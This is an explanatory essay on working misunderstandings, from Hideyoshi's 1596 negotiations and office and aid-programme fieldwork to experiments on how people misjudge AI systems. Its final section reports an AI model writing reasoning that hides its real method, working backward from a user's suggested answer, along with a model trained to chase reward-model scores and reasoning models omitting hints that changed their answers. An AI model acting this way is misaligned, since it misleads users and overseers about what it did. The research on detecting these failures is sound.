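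The two accounts may not be fully independent, since Fróis could have got his news from Konishi's circle, as Hwang did. Hideyoshi's next actions are therefore valuable evidence. Braddick reports that Japan kept seeking peace with Korea for another ten months, and that Hideyoshi was willing to withdraw completely in return for tribute or a visit from a prince. Those terms would be odd if his real grievance was that China had made him a vassal. But Braddick doubts that the title meant much to him without the trading rights, so Hideyoshi may have been less delighted than his messengers claimed.

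Craig also traces how the familiar story grew. Hwang's report went to the Korean court, which passed the news to Beijing, where the supporters of the talks soon fell into disgrace. Sun's *Myth and History* recounts that the Ming court imprisoned Shi Xing, the minister of war who had backed the talks, and that he died in 1599. In a Chinese history from soon after the war, Zhuge Yuansheng quoted Hideyoshi's angry words almost exactly as the Koreans had reported them. But he made Shen the villain and wrote as if everyone should have known from the start that the talks would fail.

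Zhuge's book had reached Japan by 1632. A later Japanese historian drew on it and moved the outburst from Shen's letter to the reading of the edict, because he thought no self-respecting Japanese ruler would have accepted vassal status. Kenneth Swope's 2009 book, which Craig calls the first serious scholarly monograph on the war in English, cites that Japanese history and repeats the scene. A popular Korean version added that Hwang had known before he sailed that the talks would fail.

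On Craig's account, a perfect translation would have changed very little. The negotiators needed to know whether Hideyoshi would leave Korea without first getting its submission, and Shen did not ask him until after the ceremony. The case would look like a warning about translation if the table had an eighth row for the familiar story, in which Hideyoshi discovered the difference when he heard the edict.

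## Fieldwork on misunderstandings in present-day organisations

Historians trying to explain Hideyoshi's anger in 1596 have to rely on the diary of a man who was not in the room. An anthropologist in an office or an aid programme can question both sides separately, and listen to what each says when the other has left, before anyone knows how the arrangement will end. Fieldworkers also find small misunderstandings that would never have reached an archive. But they can misunderstand people too, as Frauke Mörike did in Mumbai.

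### Deadlines in a Mumbai office

Mörike spent twelve months in 2013–14 with a multinational firm that had about 800 employees in three Mumbai offices. The firm advised clients on business decisions. Consultants dealt with clients and passed each project to project managers, who passed parts of it to supporting teams.

Mörike had worked in IT for more than ten years, installing software meant to make information available throughout an organisation. To her, collaboration meant that everyone on a project could see everything about it. The firm seemed to agree. At a two-day induction, managers called for "boundaryless behaviour", and new staff passed a sugar cube down a line with chopsticks to learn that every team member mattered. In the main office, 450 people sat at identical desks with no walls between them. People in the first team she followed often worked two or three to a desk. Most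 people in the second team kept a list of 20 to 25 tasks for each project, all about exchanging information. For several weeks, everything she saw fitted her idea of collaboration.

Then Mörike sat with a man she calls Naveed. It took her half a day to realise that he was working on a project she had already seen with the consultants. They had told her what the client wanted and when. Naveed had a description a few sentences long and a deadline for his own tasks, and did not seem to know the client's date. At first she wondered whether her notes were wrong. A few hours later she heard him give his supporting teams a much shorter deadline than his own.

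She later followed client projects from desk to desk. Deadlines got shorter as they were passed down from the client. One consultant explained that the data teams only started work when the deadline was close, so it was safer to give them an early deadline and keep the spare days. A project manager suspected that the consultants were hiding five to ten days, complained that they "play oversmart on us", and then set the next team an even shorter deadline. A member of that team said everybody knew the dates were impossible, and that the work went ahead anyway and was delivered late.

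For the staff, collaboration meant telling the next team whatever would get the project to the client on time. They mostly understood this about each other, since each team assumed that the others had padded their dates. Mörike had misinterpreted what they were doing, and more weeks of the same observations would not have corrected her, because people hold briefings and update databases whether they share everything or only part of what they know. She discovered the selective sharing only when she could compare what two teams knew about one project.

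Mörike then decided to keep quiet. Telling each team what the others knew would have changed what she was studying and might have caused the whole system to break down. Late in her fieldwork, a consultant quietly asked her whether a project was on track, because he had seen her with its manager that morning. She had heard that part of it might be several days late, and that the manager expected overtime to fix it and so was not telling the consultants. Mörike said something vague about how many projects were under way, and he dropped the subject.

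In *Working Misunderstandings*, her book on the firm, Mörike (2021) argues that misunderstandings were necessary and even productive for the organisation. The projects were finished, but that doesn't show that hiding the real dates helped. If the data teams started late because they expected padding, and the consultants padded the dates because the teams started late, the padding was causing part of the problem it was supposed to solve. The firm could have tested this by giving some teams the real dates.

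### AIDS programmes in Malawi

In Mumbai, people could at least tell whether the client had received the work. Success was much harder to see in the HIV prevention programmes that the sociologists Susan Watkins and Ann Swidler studied in Malawi. Foreign donors funded the programmes, and several layers of brokers connected the donors to the villagers. The brokers were educated Malawians who wrote the proposals, ran the projects and reported back. According to the University of Texas School of Law, the research team interviewed 2,000 villagers and 200 donors and brokers between 2004 and 2016.

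In *Working Misunderstandings*, Watkins and Swidler (2013) describe "fighting stigma" as a theme that made everyone happy. Western donors took it to mean defending human rights and opposing discrimination, while villagers took it to mean looking after sick relatives and neighbours, which they already believed people should do. Pastors and sheikhs, for example, strongly advised against divorcing a spouse with AIDS, because somebody had to care for the patient. Churches liked the theme partly because it let them do something about AIDS without discussing sex or condoms. The brokers could satisfy all these groups with a single programme without anyone having to ask what the others meant.

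The brokers had more trouble with the term "vulnerable women". Donors pictured poor women who needed enough power to refuse unsafe sex. Many Malawians, including the brokers, agreed that women were poor but worried about women who took men's money and infected them. They wanted to close bars in the evening or lock up sex workers. In policy meetings the brokers spoke of poverty and vulnerability, as the donors did, but afterwards Watkins and Swidler heard them talk about schoolgirl temptresses. A historian who had only the minutes of those meetings would have concluded that everyone agreed.

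Both interpretations of "fighting stigma" led to kindness towards the sick, but the two interpretations of "vulnerable women" implied opposite policies. In October 2009, police arrested sex workers and forcibly tested them for HIV, and human rights groups protested. The senior official responsible for AIDS policy objected that testing the women without also testing their clients fell short of justice, but she added that sex workers should not make money at the expense of another person's right to life. Watkins and Swidler conclude that the working misunderstandings often did not work in this case.

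Whatever the theme, the programmes nearly always consisted of training. Villagers received an allowance, which mattered in a country where the average income was below $200 a year, and brokers received a larger one. Donors could report the number of people trained as a success. Village groups soon learned what would get funded. One group asked the national AIDS commission for 1,500,000 kwacha (about $11,000), more than 98% of it for training. The group planned to raise three pigs and budgeted considerably more for training in how to keep them than for the pigs themselves.

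None of this shows that the programmes prevented infections. Watkins and Swidler say they use "work" to mean that the parties kept cooperating. Few of the programmes were designed in a way that allowed rigorous evaluation, and evaluators typically collected success stories from the people who had run a programme or were meant to benefit from it. Watkins and Swidler cite a review that found seven randomised trials of attempts to change behaviour that used biological tests instead of asking people what they did, and none of the seven attempts had a significant effect. Drug treatment, which the study does not cover, has extended millions of lives.

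The misunderstanding in the Malawian case "worked" in the sense that everyone involved could be satisfied with the programme for years, even while it failed at its stated purpose. This was possible because no one's satisfaction depended on the number of infections. A company that judges an AI agent by how many tasks it closes could have the same problem.

### A cancer research team in Texas

Marko Monteiro and Elizabeth Keating studied a team at a university in Texas that was building a computer model of how heat spreads through the prostate, so that surgeons using a laser to destroy tumours could predict the damage to the surrounding tissue. The team included mathematicians, computer scientists, engineers and medical researchers. In *Teatro anatômico digital*, Monteiro (2011) reports that he followed 32 of its meetings between November 2006 and March 2008, and that its members did not all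 share one idea of how to do research.

They managed partly through what Monteiro and Keating (2009) called the "eyeball norm". As Mörike summarises it, people presented data in a way that looked plausible to everyone, and the team could carry on without reaching a shared understanding across the disciplines. A doctoral student told Monteiro that telling colleagues the model came within 5% of the measurements might sound good, but seeing the predicted and measured temperatures lie almost on top of each other was far more convincing.

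This differs from the misunderstandings in Malawi, because a mathematician who knows that she can't follow a surgeon's reasoning has not misunderstood it. The risk is that either of them could wrongly assume the other has checked something. For example, if the surgeon takes the matching curves as proof that the model is safe to use on patients, and the mathematician means only that the model fits this experiment, they have a working misunderstanding about the graph.

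The team's first test on a live dog shows that the eyeball norm, looking at a graph together, protects a team from errors that make the picture look wrong. Earlier tests had used containers of gel and a dog's prostate set in gel. This time the data travelled between the hospital and the university's supercomputers as planned, but the temperature images contained noise that nobody had seen before. The filter meant to clean them up removed the signs of heating and left the noise. Everyone could see that the picture was useless, and the team corrected the problem in a later experiment. A filter that produced a smooth, believable but wrong picture would have been much more dangerous, because the team might not have noticed the error.

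### A photocopier that explained itself

The most useful method for studying misunderstandings between people and machines is about forty years old. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) explains that Xerox's copiers could do many things, but that this did little to sell them if customers could work only three or four functions that competitors' machines also had. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people, and someone reportedly proposed a second set to explain the first. Xerox instead tried to build a copier with a computerised expert to guide the user.

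Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using this copier for the first time. Her book on it, *Plans and Situated Actions*, came out in 1987. A talk from the year before, printed in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), describes how the system worked. It first asked what the user wanted to do, then selected a plan with a fixed series of steps and displayed instructions for each step on a screen. The last instruction on each display was an action the copier could detect, such as pressing a button or taking paper from a tray, which brought up the next display.

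Suchman had people work in pairs so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing. She then wrote out each session in four columns. Two held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the few actions it could detect. The other two held what the machine showed the users, and the designer's reason for having it respond that way.

Suppose two people are making two-sided copies on a machine of this kind, which keeps the sheets inside until the job is done. The columns might look like this:

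| Users: not detectable | Users: detectable | Machine: what users see | Machine: designer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy page 1, lift the cover and notice that it was crooked | Start button pressed | "Place the next page on the glass" | Page 1 is done |
| "Let's do that one again." They straighten page 1 | Start button pressed | "Place the next page on the glass" | Page 2 is done |
| They put page 2 on the glass | Start button pressed | "Place the next page on the glass" | Page 3 is done |

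Each display makes sense to the users and each press of the button fits the plan, so nobody has any reason to stop, even though "the next page" in the plan is always one page ahead of the page in the users' hands. The users discover the problem when they collect the copies and see page 1 on both sides of the first sheet. In the 1987 book, Suchman called this sort of trouble a garden path, in which the machine's normal response hides the user's error.

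Someone who read only the two middle columns would think the people and the machine understood each other. The outer columns show where they differed. Suchman could fill in the first column because the users talked aloud, and the last because the designers had decided in advance what each button press would mean.

People are also very good at finding meaning in meaningless responses. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The exchange ran smoothly because the students did all the interpreting. They found advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind.

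Joseph Weizenbaum had noticed something similar with ELIZA, a conversation program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA kept people talking by concealing that it understood nothing. Suchman quotes his view that a program would have to reveal its misunderstandings before it could communicate effectively. Users can't correct misunderstandings that the program hides from them.

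In 1986 Suchman said that conversation still eluded machines, and in 2021 she thought her argument held. Language models have since made much of what she said about conversation out of date. A user can tell a model that it has misread a request, and the model can ask what the user meant. But it still has no access to what the user says to a colleague at the next desk, or to the fact that a file it has been told to edit is about to become obsolete. The fourth column has also become harder to fill in, because no designer wrote down what a model should take each sentence to mean. A chain of thought could substitute for that record only if it reports what determined the response.

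### Watching people work with AI agents

Researchers have begun to observe people, mostly programmers, working with AI agents. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open problems in software projects they had already contributed to. The developers solved about half of them. Those who worked through a problem in steps did better than those who handed over the whole problem. Even the more successful developers struggled to decide when to trust the agent's answers, and to test and debug with it.

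For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. The developers liked working with AI agents but kept control of the design, and relied on their own expertise to direct the agents and judge the results.

Agents have improved greatly since then, so the success rate in the first study is out of date. The findings about developers' habits will probably hold up longer. Someone who works in small steps sees more of the agent's work and has more chances to notice that it has interpreted the task differently. As agents take on jobs that last a day or more, people have a practical reason to stop working in small steps, and a misunderstanding can then last much longer before anyone notices it.

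Suchman's columns would suit this work well. Agents usually log the files they open and the commands they run, far more than the copier recorded. An observer could compare this log with a recording of two developers discussing what they thought the agent was doing. The observer would then investigate the places where the developers' account differed from the log but the work carried on, even if the finished program passed its tests.

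### How common, and compared with what?

We can't tell from fieldwork how common working misunderstandings are. Anthropologists choose places where they have access and expect to learn something, and they write about what surprised them. Mörike's firm may be typical of large companies or unusual. Watkins and Swidler say they could give many more examples from Malawi, but a long list of misunderstandings doesn't show how often people understood each other well enough. To estimate this, observers would have to pick ordinary interactions at random and ask each party separately what they had just agreed. Even then they might miss some cases. In a footnote, Suchman cites the linguist John Gumperz's observation that people often leave a conversation thinking it "has been highly successful" and discover only later that they disagree about what was said.

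The studies also can't show whether the people involved would have done better if they had understood each other. Mörike observed one firm with hidden deadlines and no comparable firm with open ones. In Malawi, a frank discussion of what donors and villagers wanted might have produced a better programme or ended the funding.

Some evidence suggests that misunderstandings can harm a project even when it survives them. *Managing linguistic obstacles in multidisciplinary, multinational, and multilingual research projects* looks back at two teams whose members used different terms for the same things or had no term at all. The authors found that this affected how the teams communicated, how they interpreted data and what they produced. They think they could have responded more efficiently if they had known about the likely confusions from the start. That is plausible, but they too had no other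 teams for comparison, and explaining every term takes time away from other work.

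## Experiments on how people misread each other and AI

Experiments can supply the comparisons that fieldwork lacks. A researcher can create a misunderstanding on purpose, count how many people notice it, and run the same task without it. The situations are artificial, though, and participants usually have little to lose.

### Random answers and crossed conversations

The counselling experiment that Suchman cited, in which students found advice in random answers, was more a demonstration than a test. Garfinkel's *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), written for a congress in 1959, gives the details, which he later included in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ten undergraduates believed they were trying out an alternative to psychotherapy with a trainee counsellor. Each asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The answers, half of them yes and half no, had been set beforehand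 using a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student unplugged the line to the counsellor and recorded a comment.

One student had poor grades in physics. The counsellor told him that he could get a degree in the subject and improve his study habits, but a few questions later told him that he could do neither. The student concluded that he should leave university and take a commission in the air force. Students also credited the counsellor with ideas from their own questions. When this student asked whether he should go to the campus every evening to study, the counsellor answered "no", and the student reported that the counsellor had told him not to study there.

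Some students suspected a trick, but not all of them tested it. The suspicion tended to fade when the answers made sense, especially if they matched what the student already thought, as random answers will about half the time.

The main weakness of Garfinkel's experiment is that no students received real advice for comparison. Students who put the same questions to a thoughtful counsellor limited to "yes" and "no" might have made much the same comments. Garfinkel also doesn't count how many students became suspicious.

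Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, counted how many students noticed when their conversations were crossed with other people's. Two pairs of students chatted by text message at the same time, each pair about a different cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software sent their messages to someone in the other pair without any sign of the switch. Twenty students looked for differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon. Another 20 discussed which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with. Afterwards the researchers explained that some conversations had been crossed, and offered each student $3 for saying correctly whether theirs was one of them.

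The researchers dropped six students whose answers contradicted each other. Of the other 34, 13 (38%) said their conversation had not been crossed. Before the study, 20 students and professors had considered a similar scenario, and all of them expected the partner to notice.

The true share who noticed may be even lower than the remaining 62%, because some of the correct answers in the main study were probably guesses. When the researchers ran the same tasks but left the conversations alone, six of 20 people wrongly said that theirs had been crossed. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who answered correctly runs from 44% to 78%.

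Four outside judges who read the transcripts did much better, recognising 35 of the 40 crossed conversations. But the judges could take as long as they liked and did not have to keep a conversation going. They also knew that some conversations were crossed, an explanation the students did not have in mind when a strange message arrived. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people expect a partner's remarks to be relevant, and so explain away the ones that aren't. They also point out that pilots and air traffic controllers follow strict protocols, which suggests that people take more care when a misunderstanding could kill someone.

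Expectations can affect what people hear. In *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity*, Warnke and de Ruiter (2023) played listeners pairs of remarks that a single speaker had recorded. When the remarks made sense as an exchange between two people, listeners reported hearing two speakers.

### How far people agree about common words

In the chat experiment, people could at least notice the odd messages. Two people who attach different meanings to a common word may never get such a hint, and they tend to assume that they agree.

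Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant compared animals or American politicians, answering 36 questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered each question twice and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random.

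They were much worse at guessing how many other people agreed with them. They expected about two-thirds to agree, almost regardless of whether most people or hardly anyone did. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement passed about 80%. By grouping people with similar answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. In another experiment, 1,000 people judged whether words such as "slippery" applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided over whether they are graceful.

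Marti and colleagues also report that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. When a question has only two answers, agreement between random pairs can't fall much below 50%, but the researchers give figures as low as 33% for some words, so they must have measured something stricter than plain agreement. Their finding that people's guesses barely followed the real differences is more reliable.

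The experiment's main weakness is that its questions were unusual, chosen to find cases where people's interpretations diverge. Two people who disagree about whales and penguins will still point to the same finch, and their interpretations overlap in nearly every conversation about birds. But meanings varied more for the politicians than for the animals, and a disagreement about a word like "vulnerable" can affect policy, as it did in Malawi.

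### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people try it on a few and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people recruited online how likely a model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks.

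People seem to generalise about a model much as they do about each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who fussily corrects other people's grammar. We would expect that friend to write good sentences too, because people with one of these skills usually have the other. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change them.

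A language model may solve one problem and fail a very similar one. Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Users can get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also solve multivariable calculus problems but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic.

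To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict how people's estimates would change. They used its predictions to score eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1, on how well people's expectations matched what each could do. For a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at 0.569, and the lowest score was 0.466. For a user who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, below the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392.

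The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study decided whether to use a model. The respondents also saw only one answer from a model that the researchers did not name. All eight models are now obsolete, but people probably still judge models the way they would judge a friend.

### How well people judge a model's confidence

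A person who can't predict which questions a model will get wrong might still recognise a doubtful answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants never saw.

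On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who saw ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The models' internal confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations did not convey it.

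With 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, while an explanation that began "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. In the announcement of the study (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers predicted that developers could train models to give explanations that help users judge uncertainty. That seems possible, but the researchers did not train a model to do this, and no participant saw matched wording throughout.

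Better judgement did not lead to better answers either. Participants could use the model's help to answer the exam questions, and they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them didn't know enough to correct a doubtful answer, though at work they could have looked it up or asked an expert.

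The study's main weakness is its choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover every level of model confidence, so they picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected the accuracy they saw in everyday use would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions does not explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

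Work from 2026 has tested models' confidence more than how people read it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gave models questions with four possible answers and had them rate their confidence in each answer separately. Only one answer can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 135–243% when an answer appeared to come from the user and 198–315% when it appeared to be the model's own. Better wording may not solve the problem, because a model that passed on these ratings in plain words would still mislead people.

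A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. If a model is right 75% of the time and attaches "I am 75% sure" to every answer, researchers would call it well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) brings together results on realistic factual questions, in which a model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested fall within the same range. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct ones.

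Confidence matters even more for agents. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) points out that an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check its results or ask for help. A chat user can consider the words "I am not sure" before acting, but an agent may have acted on a doubtful answer before anyone reads it.

### When a better system makes a team worse

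What people have learned about where a system fails can become outdated as soon as the developer updates the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she goes on trusting it on them.

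Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a web game in which Mechanical Turk workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also work out the correct answer themselves, but this took effort and earned nothing. The researchers made the defects random so that players couldn't learn to recognise them, but players could learn where Marvin failed because its mistakes followed a pattern, such as "all blue squares". Each game had 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and for some players an update halfway through raised this to 85%.

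With the same payments, a more accurate Marvin can leave a player earning less. Suppose the old version fails on 20 blue squares out of every 100 objects. A player who has learned this works out the blue squares alone and accepts Marvin's advice on the other 80 objects, which earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. The new version gets the blue squares right but fails on 15 red circles. The player still works out the blue squares alone and accepts the advice on the other 80 objects, but that advice is now right 65 times and wrong 15 times. This earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20.

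| Version of Marvin | What the player does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Worked out by the player | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, fails on 20 blue squares | Distrusts blue squares | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| New, fails on 15 red circles | Still distrusts blue squares | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| New, fails on 15 red circles | Has learned to distrust red circles | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |
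| New, fails on 15 of the blue squares | Still distrusts blue squares | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |

Even a player who learns the new pattern perfectly earns only 20 cents more per 100 objects than before the update. Accepting one piece of wrong advice where the old version would have been right costs 20 cents. A player who makes this mistake five times before noticing the red circles will need about 500 more objects to make up the loss.

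The game's results fit this reasoning. Players whose new Marvin made new kinds of mistakes did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate one. An update helped when the new Marvin failed only where the old one had failed.

To find out whether ordinary updates cause this problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example with red circles, the score is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They trained simple programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The extra data made the programs more accurate, but the average compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

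The game was harsh because a mistake lost players four times as much as a success earned, and they had only 75 objects left after the update. But players learned the result of every decision immediately, and a simple rule described Marvin's failures, which made the game easier. Someone who uses a language model at work may find out about a mistake weeks later, if at all. These programs were much simpler than today's models, but the same arithmetic applies to any AI when an update moves its errors into cases that people have stopped checking.

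Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for each new mistake on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, while high compatibility with the old version could reduce it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. One test treated groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, as separate users. Choosing the best version for each group improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the results varied widely.

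### Did feedback, practice or warnings help?

In the game with Marvin, feedback helped players gradually learn where it failed, and their scores recovered after an update disrupted them. The pattern of failures was easier to learn when it involved few features and no randomness. But a single correct answer can also mislead people, as happened with the football puzzle. The predictions in the study by Vafa and colleagues also suggest that people learn more readily from failure. On average, people had a 46% chance of revising an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

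Practice may help less when people think their partner is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. Teams with this partner gained less from repeated sessions than all-human teams. They also did worse overall, although there was no clear difference on easy tasks. Judging from the statistics, there were only about ten all-human teams and twelve with the supposed AI. The hidden expert may also have behaved differently from an ordinary participant, so people's beliefs about the partner may not explain the whole difference.

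None of these experiments directly compared general warnings with specific ones, but the indirect evidence makes specific warnings look more promising. Garfinkel's students had a general suspicion of a trick, which faded as soon as the answers made sense. The judges who read the crossed conversations knew exactly what to look for and found most of them, though they also had more time than the students. The words "I am not sure" made people more cautious about a particular answer.

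Developers could give a specific warning after an update by running both versions on the same cases and listing those that only the old one got right. In the example, a player who was warned about the red circles but still distrusted blue squares would earn 65 × $0.04 = $2.60 per 100 objects instead of $0.20. To earn the full $3.40, the player would also have to be told that the advice on blue squares was now right. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how a system has changed, but players in their game had to work out the changes from their losses. For a language model that people use for thousands of tasks, any list of cases that only the old version got right would be incomplete.

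## Tests of whether AI models work the way they appear to

Researchers can check an account of how a model works by examining its internal activity, or by changing one thing in its input and seeing whether the answer changes as the account predicts.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that answer, it describes the method children learn at school, adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1 and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared this description with what happened inside the model.

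A language model consists of many layers of simple computing units, which are hard to interpret because most of them do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate them. Each of its 30 million parts, called features, often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activated them, and drew a graph of how some features had strengthened others in producing a particular answer. They then suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they had predicted from the graph.

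For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel routes. In the approximate one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other dealt only with the last digit, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table led from the final 6 and 9 to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1.

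The graph had the same features when the sum appeared in the conversation where Claude described the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that did not give it access to its own method.

Both methods give 95, but they could lead to different mistakes. A person who adds in columns may forget to carry, but only when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, so that mistake can't happen with 32 + 45. Claude's answer could be off by ten even on that sum if its rough estimate were bad.

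The schoolbook account also omits the other contexts in which the model adds. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which is good evidence that the 6-and-9 feature does the addition it is named for.

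Steps that a model writes before its answer can mislead in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude cannot work out that cosine directly, and the user said they had got a final answer of 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get this. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning arrived at the new one every time. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone can test a model by changing the suggested answer in this way, without looking inside it.

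### What internal analysis can miss

The graphs are interpretations too, and they can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They describe an imitation of the model rather than the model itself, and they leave out how the model decides which earlier words to use. In the cosine problem, for example, the graph shows how Claude used the user's 4 but not why it did. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find in that case, but an investigator looking for an unknown fault would not.

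Swapping features is a strong test, but an account can pass it and still be incomplete. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reasoned from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", as the two-step account predicts. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both accounts were partly right.

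A different team had trained another model to seek high scores from a program that rated its answers. The program supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem and to recipes with chocolate. Suppressing the model's features for these scoring biases cut the chance that it would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, but that answer came mostly from ordinary cooking features. The model had apparently learned a habit of suggesting chocolate as well as a general tendency to seek high scores. That general tendency therefore explains the extra verse but only part of the soup recommendation.

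Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss internal steps that matter for safety. The method can refute a particular explanation, as it did with the model's claim to have carried the 1, but a graph without alarming steps is weak evidence that the model's computation has none.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Most tests of chains of thought measure faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning includes what determined the answer. They do this without looking inside the model, by planting a known influence. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include it.

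Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models disclose hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar hints. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Larger models did not reliably disclose hints more often.

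Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and judged whether it depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models to judge.

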